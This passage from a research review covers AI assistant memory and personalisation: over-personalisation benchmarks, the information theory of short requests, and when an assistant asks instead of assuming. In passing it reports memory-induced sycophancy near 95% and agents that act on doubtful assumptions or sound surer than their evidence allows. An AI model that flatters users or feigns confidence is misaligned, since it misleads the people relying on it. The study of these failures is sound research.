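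$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2,$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a correct statement and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. The system scored 0.17, against 0.36 for a version that could not search its older statements. But simply giving every statement a confidence of 76% would have scored about 0.18, so by this measure the individual scores added little. They did err on the side of caution, which is the safer direction for an assistant that may act on them.

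Many of the errors resembled the golf case. The system sometimes gave too much weight to one hobby or a recent purchase, and one participant said the emails in that account did not represent their life. The researchers also ran a version that watched five people's screens for five days, and its accuracy was similar. Screen activity gives the system much more information, but it still shows what a person looked at more clearly than why they looked at it.

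### Training a model to keep a short memory

Jiang and colleagues took a different approach. Instead of designing rules for what to store, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train a small model to write its own memory. The model reads a long history in chunks of up to 5,000 tokens. After each chunk $C_i$ it rewrites its memory $M_i$, which can hold at most 2,048 tokens, and at the end it answers a question $q$ using only the final memory:

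$$M_i = f_\theta(C_i, M_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{y} = f_\theta(M_T, q).$$

The model updates its memory before it knows the question, so it has to anticipate what will matter. If the final answer fits the user's preference, training rewards every memory update that led to it. One resulting memory recorded that the user liked outdoor activities in spring but avoided grassy areas because of a mild pollen allergy.

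With this memory, the model answered 55% of multiple-choice questions and 61% of open-ended ones correctly. The same small model scored 54% and 56% when trained to read the whole history instead, and GPT-5-Chat scored about 46% on both. A good profile one-sixteenth the length of the full history can therefore be at least as useful.

The training works because each simulated user comes with a list of their true preferences, which the software can check an answer against. Real users don't come with such a list, so a developer would have to reward something observable instead, such as whether the user accepted the suggestion. That would bring back the potato chip problem.

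### Predicting real and simulated users

*MemoryCD* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested models on data from real Amazon customers with long histories of ratings and reviews. With a customer's full history of book reviews in the prompt, GPT-5 predicted their next book ratings with an average error of 0.33 stars. For home and kitchen products, the average error was 0.26 stars.

Much of this accuracy requires no knowledge of the customer. In a separate comparison on home and kitchen products, GPT-5 was off by only 0.43 stars when it had no customer history. Adding the same customers' electronics reviews reduced the error to 0.30, while adding their book reviews made much less difference. Evidence about a person seems to transfer well only between similar kinds of choice, which is a reason for caution when an assistant uses shopping receipts to plan a dinner.

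The models did worse at ranking products by how much a customer would want them, which is closer to what an assistant does when it picks a restaurant. On a scale where 1 is perfect, GPT-5's first choice scored 0.44 for electronics but only 0.15 for books. A memory system that summarised the history raised the book score to 0.23, but GPT-5 still predicted book ratings better from the full history. No method was best at everything. Star ratings are also unusually clear evidence, because they record how much the customer liked the product, which photos and receipts do not.

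*Towards Natural Personalization* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced RealPref, a benchmark with 100 synthetic users that tests how well models follow preferences expressed in different ways. A simulated user might state a preference directly, mention it during a longer conversation, hint at it with a metaphor or rhetorical question, or reveal it gradually by describing experiences over several conversations. Models followed preferences less well when the preferences were less explicit and when the history contained more unrelated conversation. Adding one sentence that reminded the model to review the user's past preferences helped considerably.

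Guo and colleagues also tested whether models could extend a preference to a new area, for example from cruelty-free cosmetics to eco-friendly cleaning products, and scores dropped again. It isn't obvious that an assistant should always make that inference. The simulated users had the second preference because the researchers gave it to them, but a real person might care about animal testing and still buy ordinary bleach.

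Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. But even the strongest agents solved only slightly more than half of *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), a broader benchmark published in August that combines data from several platforms.

### Holding a guess back

A system that must either record a guess or forget it often records it too soon. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), five models wrote memory notes after chats about everyday tasks such as organising a garage. When the user had made one passing remark, 78% to 100% of the notes, depending on the model, mentioned anxiety, numbers or forms, compared with at most 5% when the user hadn't made the remark.

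Kim, Shah and Wang (2026), in *Not Yet in the Profile*, propose keeping such guesses separate until there is more evidence. In their example, a fantasy fan gives a fantasy drawing guide three stars out of five. The user may be tiring of fantasy, or may just not like drawing guides much. They then give a fantasy novel five stars and another drawing guide three, which favours the second explanation. A system that had recorded a loss of interest in fantasy after the first rating would have started making worse predictions.

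In the book data, 6.3% of ratings were low ratings for a genre that the user usually rated highly. After 64% of these low ratings, the user gave the same genre at least four stars within the next ten interactions, compared with 78% after a high rating. A low rating therefore carries some information, but most did not mark a lasting change in preference.

The system has three parts. The Profile contains claims with enough support, and it is the only part the prediction model can read. The Buffer contains unresolved guesses, the evidence for and against them, and what would settle them. The Rulebook contains rules specific to the user, such as how much evidence a guess needs before it enters the Profile. In the golf case, the Buffer could contain the observation that the user often visits golf courses, the two possible reasons (playing or accompanying someone), and a note that a photo of them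 playing would help to decide.

To train the system, the researchers used old records in which they already knew what each user did next. A "teacher" model saw those later actions and guided a "student" model that did not, so that the student learned which guesses were worth recording. They then compared the system with rivals that had equally short profiles:

| Test | Best rival, all predictions | Kim and colleagues, all predictions | Best rival, after ambiguous behaviour | Kim and colleagues, after ambiguous behaviour |
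|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book ratings (average error in stars, lower is better) | 0.594 | 0.580 | 0.741 | 0.687 |
| Film tags (correct) | 50.6% | 53.1% | 46.5% | 49.7% |
| Answers to users' questions (0 to 1) | 0.402 | 0.416 | 0.402 | 0.423 |

The gains are small overall but larger after ambiguous behaviour, where the design should help most. Extra storage space does not fully explain the gains. In the film test, replacing the Buffer and Rulebook with a plain notepad of the same size recovered only about half of the benefit.

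Guesses moved directly from the Buffer into the Profile less often than the Buffer's description suggests. Between 64% and 79% were still in the Buffer when the records ended, and in the book test the system moved only 21 of 942 directly into the Profile. It more often used guesses as background evidence, citing them in 15% to 18% of its changes to the Profile.

Kim and colleagues tested the system only on existing records, without a user study. In live use, an assistant's suggestions would influence the later behaviour it was waiting to observe, making that behaviour weaker evidence of the user's preferences. Waiting is also impractical when someone needs an answer now. If a parent asks on Thursday for weekend plans, the assistant cannot wait for more photos to settle whether they like golf, but it could ask them.

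## How a profile changes the reading of a request

A profile makes some readings of a short request more likely than others, so the user can say less and still get what they want. It can also mislead the assistant when the user wants something unusual. Information theory gives rough estimates of both effects.

### The arithmetic of a short request

Suppose that "book dinner for Friday" could mean a table at any of 64 restaurants, and the assistant has no reason to favour one over another. Entropy measures this uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question that splits the probability in half:

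$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability that the user wants restaurant $i$. With 64 equally likely restaurants, the entropy is $\log_2 64 = 6$ bits, so the user would have to answer six such questions or put the same amount of information into the request. If a profile narrows the choice to eight equally likely restaurants, the entropy falls to $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits, and the user has to supply only three bits.

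People can also say less when they talk to each other, because listeners use context to choose between the possible meanings of an ambiguous phrase. *On the origin of ambiguity in efficient communication* (2011) suggests that ambiguity may result from language being optimised rather than poorly designed.

The saving disappears if the user wants one of the 56 restaurants that the profile excluded, because three more answers will then lead the assistant to the wrong restaurant. Singling out an option with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches zero. The user could avoid this with an explicit instruction naming the restaurant, but may not realise that they need to give one.

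A profile that allows for other choices does much better. Suppose it assigns the eight favoured restaurants a combined probability of 90% and spreads the other 10% over the remaining 56. Identifying a favoured restaurant then takes 3.2 bits and identifying any other takes 9.1, compared with six if the assistant knew nothing about the user. If the user wants a favoured restaurant nine times out of ten, the average is about 3.75 bits. The average stays below six as long as the user wants a favoured restaurant more than about 52% of the time.

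These figures measure how much the user has to say, not how much harm a mistake does, so booking a noisy room counts the same as serving a meal with gluten. They also assume that the user knows what the assistant expects and so can tell when to say more. *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* (2018) belongs to a line of research on what happens when sender and receiver have different expectations. A user who has never looked at their profile is much like a sender whose expectations differ from the receiver's.

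### Three ways to read the same words

Feng, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?*, distinguish three kinds of assistant by how they use memory. Write $q$ for the request, $m$ for the memory and $i$ for a possible intent. Leaving out the wording of the reply, their formulas are:

| Assistant | Probability of an intent | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Non-personalised | $P(i \mid q) \propto \text{Semantic}(q, i)\,P(i)$ | Gives everyone the same answer |
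| Literal | $P(i \mid q, m) \propto \text{Semantic}(q, m, i)\,P(i \mid m)$ | Uses notes that don't apply |
| Pragmatic | $P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\,P(i \mid m)$ | Misjudges how the user talks |

"Semantic" stands for how well an intent matches the text in meaning. The non-personalised assistant considers only the request. The literal assistant reads the notes and the request together, as if the user had just typed both. The pragmatic assistant considers how this user would have phrased each intent, so what they left out can also count as evidence. Feng and colleagues took this idea from Rational Speech Acts theory, which models how listeners work out what speakers mean.

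Take a user who asks for a dinner suggestion and says nothing else. From memory, the assistant puts the probability that they want spicy food at 0.8. If they did want it, they would leave it unsaid half the time. If they didn't, they would send the same plain request 90% of the time, and otherwise add something like "nothing too hot". Then

$$P(\text{spicy} \mid \text{plain request}) = \frac{0.8 \times 0.5}{0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.40}{0.58} \approx 0.69.$$

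Spicy food is still the best single guess, but the chance that it is wrong has risen from one in five to nearly one in three. A list of suggestions should probably include something mild.

The probability that the user wants spice depends heavily on how often they leave that wish unsaid, which the assistant has to estimate. A user who trusts the assistant to remember might leave it unsaid 90% of the time. Their silence would then carry no information, and the probability would stay at 0.8. For a user who leaves it unsaid only 10% of the time, the probability would fall to 0.31.

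The words the user does include matter in the same way. Suppose they ask for "something my parents will enjoy", and this wording is five times as likely from someone who doesn't want spicy food tonight. The odds in favour of spicy food then drop from 4:1 to 4:5, a probability of 0.44. A literal assistant would match the request about food to the note about food and probably suggest a curry.

### Telling when a preference applies

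Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called RPEval to test this judgement. GPT-4.1 wrote everyday requests from 100 scenarios, such as family trips and buying presents. For each request, it then wrote three kinds of preferences: those the assistant should ignore, those it should consider alongside general suggestions ("support"), and those that should determine the answer ("dominate"). When someone asks for a restaurant, liking spicy food is a "support" preference and being vegetarian is a "dominate" preference. The full set has 8,255 request-preference pairs, and people checked the 953 in the main test set.

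The table gives the percentage that people and models classified correctly. The last column shows how often the models left out an irrelevant preference when they wrote an answer. In both tests, the prompt reminded the models to judge whether preferences applied.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate | Ignored in a written answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% | 38% |
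| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% | 4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% | 2% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% | 8% |

All four models that Feng and colleagues tested used irrelevant preferences most of the time. When there were several preferences to classify at once, people got all of them right in 73% of cases and the models in 2% to 6%. Feng and colleagues also conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring irrelevant preferences, but the evidence for this is weaker. Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, did best in its written answers but worst at classification, and four models are too few to establish a trend.

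The comparison somewhat overstates human performance, because annotators who disagreed with GPT-4.1's label saw its reasoning and could change their minds, and the researchers discarded any item on which someone still disagreed. The test therefore contains mostly clear cases, which also makes the models' failures harder to excuse. In one failure, a parent asked for healthy dishes for a child who had started to like vegetables. GPT-4.1 had a note about the parent's own interest in protein, and it suggested chicken rolls and a beef salad. In another, a user who liked challenging routes asked for a family drive, and the model proposed an unpaved gravel road and a hike on an unrestored part of the Great Wall.

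Newer models have the same weakness. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.6, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen 3.8 Max. It paired each request and preference with two situations, only one of which should have led the model to use the preference. In their written answers, the models used the preference in both situations in 71% (GPT-6 Astra) to 92% (Grok 4.6) of pairs. The best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, got both answers right in only 18.3% of pairs.

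In one pair, the stored preference is that the user accepts no coffee except single-origin, poured by hand. They want advice on what to get at a market, but the credit left on their wristband covers only coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 began its answer with "Skip the urn" and recommended visiting another shop later. But when choosing from four ready-made replies, it picked the one recommending the urn coffee. This gap was typical. Even on pairs where a model had picked a suitable reply for both situations, it used the preference in both of the answers it wrote itself at least 72% of the time.

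The scoring may rate the models slightly lower than users would. Lu and colleagues excluded answers that offered one option based on the preference and one that was not, although a user might be happy with such an answer. But in the coffee case the assistant had information about the wristband, so it did not need to hedge.

### Why irrelevant memories get used

Over-personalisation means applying stored information about a user where it is irrelevant, unwanted or wrong. In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for its causes with 1,700 questions based on the long conversation histories of 20 users. They tested GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and three Qwen3 models, each without memory and with four different memory systems. Adding memory lowered scores by 26% to 61%.

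Some of that drop was inevitable, because a model without memory has almost nothing to misuse. On questions unrelated to the user's interests, such as one about the difference between the web protocols HTTP and HTTPS from someone who often talks about cooking, GPT-4o-mini scored almost 100 out of 100 without memory and between 38 and 78 with it. The more elaborate memory systems, which summarise memories or link them together, generally did worse than simple retrieval of past text.

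Part of the trouble is that memory systems, which search for the entries closest to the request, tend to return some even when none is close. These entries then become part of the model's input. Hu and colleagues found that models gave memory more than twice as much attention as the request, after adjusting for length. Attention here is the weight a model gives each part of its input as it produces the next word.

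Feng and colleagues directly observed a memory changing an answer, which high attention to the memory would not show by itself. The assistant had a note that the user enjoyed a lively home and often organised small reunions. When the user asked for a Valentine's present for a moody cat, the note made words such as "lively" and "reunion" much more probable in the answer, and the suggestions shifted towards a party.

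Requiring a closer match between memory and request would remove some of these notes, but many unsuitable notes match the request closely. OP-Bench includes "baiting" questions that resemble the user's interests without being about them. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 95 on these without memory and between 22 and 40 with it. In PairPref, a classifier that saw only the preference and the request judged the preference usable in 99.4% of pairs. The reason to set the preference aside was in the situation, which the classifier did not see.

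A model that personalises its responses may also make claims about the user that its notes don't support. In *The Personalization Mirage* (2026), 12 models wrote personalised content from a few facts about a user, and 35% to 49% of their personalised claims had no support in those facts. For instance, an assistant with a note that a user runs might write as if they were training for a race.

### When accurate notes are still unwelcome

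Irrelevance is only one kind of over-personalisation. *PersonaMem-v3* includes five tasks in which the assistant should hold back in some way. The scores cover eight combinations of a model and a way of reading the user's history, using GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6:

| Situation | What the assistant should do | Scores |
|---|---|---|
| A general question | Answer without bringing in unrelated preferences | 75–87% |
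| A sensitive event in the user's history | Help without mentioning it | 38–77% |
| A topic the user has ruled out, or an awkward moment | Leave the personal detail out | 60–83% |
| Repeated recommendations in a feed | Move on to other topics | 60–85% |
| Repeated chatbot questions | Stop returning to the same preference | 81–98% |

An assistant recommending a hotel, for example, shouldn't mention the user's past interest in cosmetic surgery. The mention would be unwelcome even if the assistant's record is accurate.

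The researchers expected an "over-personalization tax", meaning that models with better access to user information would also overuse it more. Their results were mixed. On three of these tasks, GPT-5.5 scored 75% when it read the user's full history and 71% when it read a short profile it had written itself. Gemini 3.5 Flash did better with its profile, scoring 70% compared with 57% with the full history. On the sensitive-event task, Gemini revealed private information in 37% of its answers when it used the full history and 6.5% when it used its profile.

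The researchers suggest that Gemini treats a profile as background, while GPT-5.5 treats it as material that is safe to use. But when they swapped the profiles, both models showed more restraint with the one GPT-5.5 had written, so a profile's content seems to matter as well as how a model treats it.

An assistant can also keep using notes that are out of date. *PersonaMem-v3* includes temporary preferences, such as those tied to planning a cruise or shipping a car. After these had expired, GPT-5.5 still relied on them in 26% of cases when it used its own profile of the user, and in 51% when a system called Mem0 retrieved separate facts for it. A note about a finished cruise still closely matches questions about travel, so a search by topic will keep retrieving it.

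A preference about style can also change the substance of an answer. *Remembered as Brief* tested five models on 20 questions whose answers depend on the user's priorities, such as whether to buy term or whole life insurance. The models chose for the user without explaining the trade-off in 0% to 3% of answers when the memory was neutral, and in 3% to 38%, depending on the model, when it held a preference for short answers. Typing "keep it simple" can have the same effect, and raised the rate for the most resistant model from 3% to 30%. But a user who has just typed those words at least knows why the answer is short.

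### Which answers users prefer

The tests so far rely mostly on language models or fixed rules to decide when personalisation is appropriate. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) instead asked 87 people to compare pairs of answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. A model had written one answer using the person's memories and the other without them.

| Instruction to the model | Preferred answer with memory | Preferred answer without | About the same |
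|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they meaningfully improve the answer | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The differences in the top two rows are small, but pushing the model to personalise clearly didn't help. Results also varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. Under the middle instruction, people preferred answers that used memory from Claude Opus 5 (48% to 37%) and GPT-5.2 (44% to 35%), but strongly preferred answers without it from Gemini 3.1 Pro (60% to 31%).

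These figures do not show how often memory helps in everyday use, because the researchers chose, for each person, the 15 queries out of about 100 where memory changed the answer most. People's choices were also rather unstable. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later and favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

Automated judges chose personalised answers much more often than users did. In the comparisons where users had a strong preference, they chose the answer with memory 45% of the time. GPT-5.2 chose it 67% of the time, and a model built to score answers for training chose it 81% of the time. Training an assistant on those scores would teach it to personalise more than its users wanted.

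The researchers also trained a model on the users' own judgements, and it correctly predicted their strong preferences 73% of the time. Its two most influential features were whether the answer with memory had more headings and whether it was longer. Next came how relevant the memories were and whether the evidence justified the assumptions about the user. People may therefore sometimes have preferred a personalised answer for reasons unrelated to personalisation.

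### Reminders, filters and headings

The easiest remedy is to tell the model that some preferences may not apply. In RPEval, this reminder raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at classifying irrelevant preferences only from 26% to 28%. Lu and colleagues tried a stricter prompt that distinguished whether a preference was true from whether it applied. With this prompt, GPT-6 Astra wrote suitable answers to both situations in 27% of pairs, up from 18%, but it still used the preference in both situations in 54%. When choosing from ready-made replies, seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it did apply.

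Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off with methods that check or condense memories before the model answers. The methods that reduced over-personalisation most, by up to 20%, often made the model worse at recalling and using information about the user, by up to 8.5%. Those that preserved this ability reduced over-personalisation by at most 6.7%.

Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, kept every memory but changed how the model saw them. Products often supply memories as one long list. The researchers had a language model sort them under headings such as health, finance and schedule, and add new headings where needed:

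- **Personal:** likes classical music
- **Family:** husband is called Mark
- **Health:** has diabetes
- **Schedule:** has a trip in May

PersistBench is a benchmark on which models misuse irrelevant memories in a median of 53% of cases. In a test of seven models on this benchmark, headings reduced the use of memories from unrelated parts of the user's life in every model, by 8.8 percentage points on average. The models were Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-4.7. They also missed slightly fewer useful memories with headings (20.7%, down from 23.3%). A fixed set of eleven headings reduced misuse by only 5.7 points, and subheadings reduced it by 4.2.

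By comparison, a filter that dropped memories below a similarity threshold cut misuse from 56% to 24%, but raised the rate of missed useful memories from 23% to 71%. Headings avoid that increase and require no change to the model, so they seem worth adopting. But they still leave misuse at around 47%. The benchmark also supplies only about 16 memories at a time, far fewer than a long-term user may have. Headings left the rate of memory-induced sycophancy, in which a model agrees with or flatters a user because of beliefs or traits in memory, almost unchanged at near 95%.

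Feng and colleagues tried to build a pragmatic assistant. Their method, RP-Reasoner, chooses whether to ignore, support or follow each preference. It uses two prompts to rank these options, one by how naturally the user's words would express each intent and the other by how likely someone with that preference would be to want each one. It then adds the two ranks for each option, picks the option with the lowest total, and has the model answer accordingly.

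With RP-Reasoner, the four models left out irrelevant preferences in 70% to 78% of their written answers. A prompt to reason step by step lowered the figure to 2% or less, though it also told the model to combine the user's preferences with the situation. On failures collected from a commercial assistant, RP-Reasoner handled every preference correctly in 73% of cases, compared with 48% for a plain prompt. When several preferences competed, it got all of them right in at most about a quarter of written answers.

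Using ranks also loses information. In the spicy food example, the wording favours no spice (0.9 to 0.5) and the memory favours spice (0.8 to 0.2). Each option therefore ranks first once and second once, and RP-Reasoner breaks such ties at random, even though the full calculation favours spice by more than two to one.

None of these methods can make up for a fact missing from both the request and the memory, such as Friday's dinner being a birthday party for ten people.

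## When to ask instead of assuming

An assistant that doesn't know whether Friday's dinner is for two people or ten can ask. But answering questions takes some of the effort that memory was supposed to save, and an assistant that asked about everything would save the user little. Whether to ask depends on how likely the guess is to be right, how serious a mistake would be, and how much the user minds the question.

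### Horvitz's thresholds

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, turned the choice between asking and assuming into a calculation. He wanted to combine the two approaches that Maes and Shneiderman had debated. His program LookOut read each email a user opened and estimated the probability that they wanted to schedule something. Depending on that estimate, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

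Write $p$ for the probability that the user has the goal in question. Each response $r$ has one utility if they do and another if they don't, so its expected utility is

$$EU(r) = p\,u(r, \text{goal}) + (1-p)\,u(r, \text{no goal}).$$

An unwanted question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, but asking before a wanted action wastes a little time. Let $p$ be the probability that the user wants the action. Doing nothing is best when $p$ is low, asking is best when it is in the middle, and acting is best when it is high. LookOut's users could directly set the two thresholds at which the best response changes.

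Someone who says "book dinner for Friday" clearly wants the assistant to do something, so only the threshold between asking and acting matters. Now let $p$ be the chance that an inferred preference is right, $L$ the cost of acting on a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a question. If the user's answer settles the matter, asking costs $c$ and acting costs $(1-p)L$ on average. The assistant should ask when

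$$(1-p)L > c, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}.$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 20$, it should ask whenever it is less than 95% sure. Some invented costs for the dinner request show how far the threshold moves with the stakes:

| What the assistant might get wrong | Cost of the mistake, if a question costs 1 | Ask if less sure than |
|---|---|---|
| The room is a little loud | 2 | 50% |
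| The table is for the wrong number of people | 20 | 95% |
| A guest who can't eat gluten is served it | 1,000 | 99.9% |

An assistant that is 90% sure of all three details should go ahead on noise and ask about the other two.

The burden of a question also varies. Horvitz found that people wanted to spend more time on longer emails before accepting help, so LookOut adjusted its timing to message length. Fatigue also adds to the burden. If the fifth question in a row has a burden of 4 instead of 1, the threshold for assuming the party size falls from 95% to 80%.

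### What an answer is worth

Some answers settle only part of the matter, and others make no difference to what the assistant should do. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, allow for this by comparing the best action now with the best action after each possible answer $y$ to a question $q$:

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,V(b_y) - V(b).$$

Here $b$ is what the assistant currently believes about the user's wishes, $b_y$ is what it would believe after answer $y$, and $V$ is the expected value of the best action given those beliefs. The assistant asks the most valuable question if its value outweighs the burden of asking it. A question has no value if the assistant would choose the same restaurant after every answer, however unsure it is about the user's wishes.

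Dong and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash estimate these quantities in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight selection and online shopping. The method matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives by hand. One alternative had the model ask questions until its confidence passed a fixed threshold, but a single threshold cannot suit both high and low stakes. In one test, a correct animal guess earned 1 point and a correct diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.1 points per question, the model following the simple rule would ask when its confidence was below 90% for the animal and below 99% for the diagnosis.

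The method still relies on the model to list what the user might want. If the model doesn't list a birthday party as a possibility, the method will assign no value to asking how many people are coming. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem in testing by using optimisation tasks, in which software can calculate exactly how much each missing fact could change the best decision, but no comparable calculation exists for a real user's dinner plans.

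Memory can make a question more valuable, because the assistant can reuse the answer. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an airline seat preference, where asking carries a penalty of 0.15 and knowing the answer improves each booking by 0.05. The question isn't worth asking for a single flight, but over four flights the benefit adds up to 0.20, which exceeds the penalty. In the paper's simulation of 20 tasks, 34.4% of the missing preferences worth asking about were worth it only because the answers could be reused. A method that considered only the current task learned 5.1% of these preferences, while one that counted future uses learned 80.3%.

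In the same simulation, asking about every unknown preference left users worse off than asking nothing, and so did asking about whatever a language model rated most worth knowing. Wang and colleagues also count the risk of disclosing sensitive information as a drawback of asking.

Learned preferences do not fully replace what people say at the time. Participants in a user study in *MultiSessionCollab* (2026) found an agent with memory more personalised and effective than one without, but some said that relying on its learned preferences worked less well than restating their preferences during the session. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) found that models could generally uncover unstated preferences through conversation, but their success varied widely between tasks.

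### When the assistant is too sure

The rule depends on $p$ being accurate. Suppose an assistant is right 80% of the time when it reports 95% confidence. With $c = 1$ and $L = 20$, it calculates an expected loss from acting of $0.05 \times 20 = 1$, the same as from asking. The actual expected loss from acting is $0.2 \times 20 = 4$. An assistant with the same accuracy but slightly higher confidence will act without asking, and its users will lose four times as much on average as if it had asked.

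Language models often make this kind of error. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan et al., 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, on general questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and often underconfident on easy ones. They reported 34% confidence in guessing a person's age at death to within a year, but had about a 10% chance of being right. Reasoning models were much better calibrated than chat models on these questions, so newer assistants may do better than the averages.

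There is less evidence about how confident models are when they predict user preferences. *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations* (2026) tested two small models on predicting whether particular users would like or dislike online comments in Luxembourgish. Both were overconfident, and a simple statistical method beat them on accuracy and calibration. Longer histories made the models more accurate but less confident, so more memory does not necessarily make an assistant more confident. Further training on the task substantially reduced the calibration error.

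Confidence can also be too uniform to be useful. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), models' average confidence stayed between 67% and 86% in every condition, although the share of recommended items that actually existed in the catalogue varied widely. The paper tested whether items existed, not whether they matched users' tastes, but the ask-or-act rule would not work if confidence about preferences were just as uniform. An assistant that always reports about 75% confidence would ask about every detail if the threshold were 95% and about none if it were 50%.

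Even a clear statement of the stakes may not change what a model does. *Good Memory Has ECC* (2026) tested a vision-language model, InternVL3.5 30B, on questions about synthetic text under two scoring schemes. Under the first, the prompt told the model to answer only if it was more than 25% confident. Under the second, it had to be more than 80% confident, because a wrong answer would lose four points. The model answered every question under the first scheme and 99.8% under the second, with about 82% accuracy in both.

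### Whether assistants with memory ask enough

An assistant with memory has to recognise which missing details its records can supply and which only the user knows. *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability with 130 tasks on a simulated iPhone and a record of 3,051 past events for one fictional user. When that user says "book me my usual restaurant for tomorrow", the assistant can find the restaurant in past reservations but has to ask about the time and the number of people.

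All seven agents asked too little. The tasks contained an average of 0.89 details only the user could supply, but the agents sent only 0.08 to 0.35 messages per task asking for information. Claude Opus 5 did best, completing 91.6% of the required actions, but it asked for only 44% of the details it could not know and got everything right in 47.7% of tasks. Between 23% and 40% of the agents' questions were unnecessary or repeated.

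With more history, the agents asked fewer questions but were no better at noticing what the history lacked. Their questions became more relevant because they stopped asking for facts already on record. But one model, Qwen3.8-27B, asked for 33.6% of the details only the user could provide when it had no history, and only 21.2% when it had all of it. Its reasoning often mentioned asking before it settled on a guess. In other failures, the agents did not notice that there was a choice to make, as when one booked a round trip on the dates the app had filled in.

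Ning and colleagues then told two agents to look for gaps and ask about them before starting. Claude Sonnet 5 went from asking for 26% of the details only the user could provide to 85%, and its success rate rose from 39.2% to 53.8%, but the share of its questions that were necessary fell from 60% to 43%. It sent about 1.1 more messages per task, or roughly eight for each additional success. If a failed task is as bad for the user as answering 20 questions, the extra messages are worthwhile, though the simulated user could not tire of answering as a real one might.

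Agents may also fail to question a preference that has become doubtful. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, give the example of a user who says she likes savoury food, later mentions exploring bakeries and eventually says she has come to enjoy something sweet. The researchers had people choose between possible replies in 500 such conversations, across five languages:

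| Preferred reply | Preference established | Preference uncertain | Preference revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on the original preference | 90.4% | 8.5% | 6.2% |
| Ask for missing information | 2.4% | 27.0% | 20.0% |
| Check whether it still holds | 2.0% | 28.4% | 24.6% |
| Offer options without committing | 4.0% | 26.6% | 23.0% |
| Adjust to the new evidence | 1.2% | 9.5% | 26.2% |

Eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, mainly acted on the user's original preference in 59% of their replies when it was uncertain and 52% when the user had revised it. For uncertain preferences, they picked a suitable reply from a list 82% of the time but wrote one only 37% of the time, a gap similar to the one Lu and colleagues found. The people in this study were judging conversations, so they did not have to answer the questions they favoured. Even so, they overwhelmingly rejected replies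 that mainly acted on the original preference, which was the models' most common approach.

The way developers score assistants may encourage them to assume instead of ask. *PERMA* (2026), a benchmark for assistants with memory, gives its top mark only to answers that use the user's history without expressing uncertainty or making further requests. An answer that reaches the same result but expresses uncertainty gets a lower mark. That makes sense when the history settles the question, but training an assistant on such scores could easily teach it to sound sure when the history does not.

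### Remembering how much to ask

People differ in how many questions they will put up with, and an assistant could learn this too. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents learn when to clarify, confirm or act alone. Four simulated users, based on renamed characters from *The Big Bang Theory* and *The Office*, reacted to an agent's behaviour over 99 sessions but never named the setting they wanted.

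Agents without memory chose the right way to interact 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. A memory file that the agent read in full raised this to 59.2%, but three systems that searched for relevant memories stayed at about 50%. The searches usually returned what had happened in earlier tasks and left out how the user felt about it. In one case, a user had objected to an unprompted reminder. All three systems had stored the objection, but none retrieved it when the agent was deciding whether to contact the user again.

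Agents using the file often applied a work preference to personal matters, or the reverse. If a user told an assistant to stop checking with them about meetings, it might then message their family without checking. Telling the agents the right setting solved most of the selection problem, but under two settings for how to gather missing information, they still tended to ask too little and assume the rest.

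### Acting while stating the assumption

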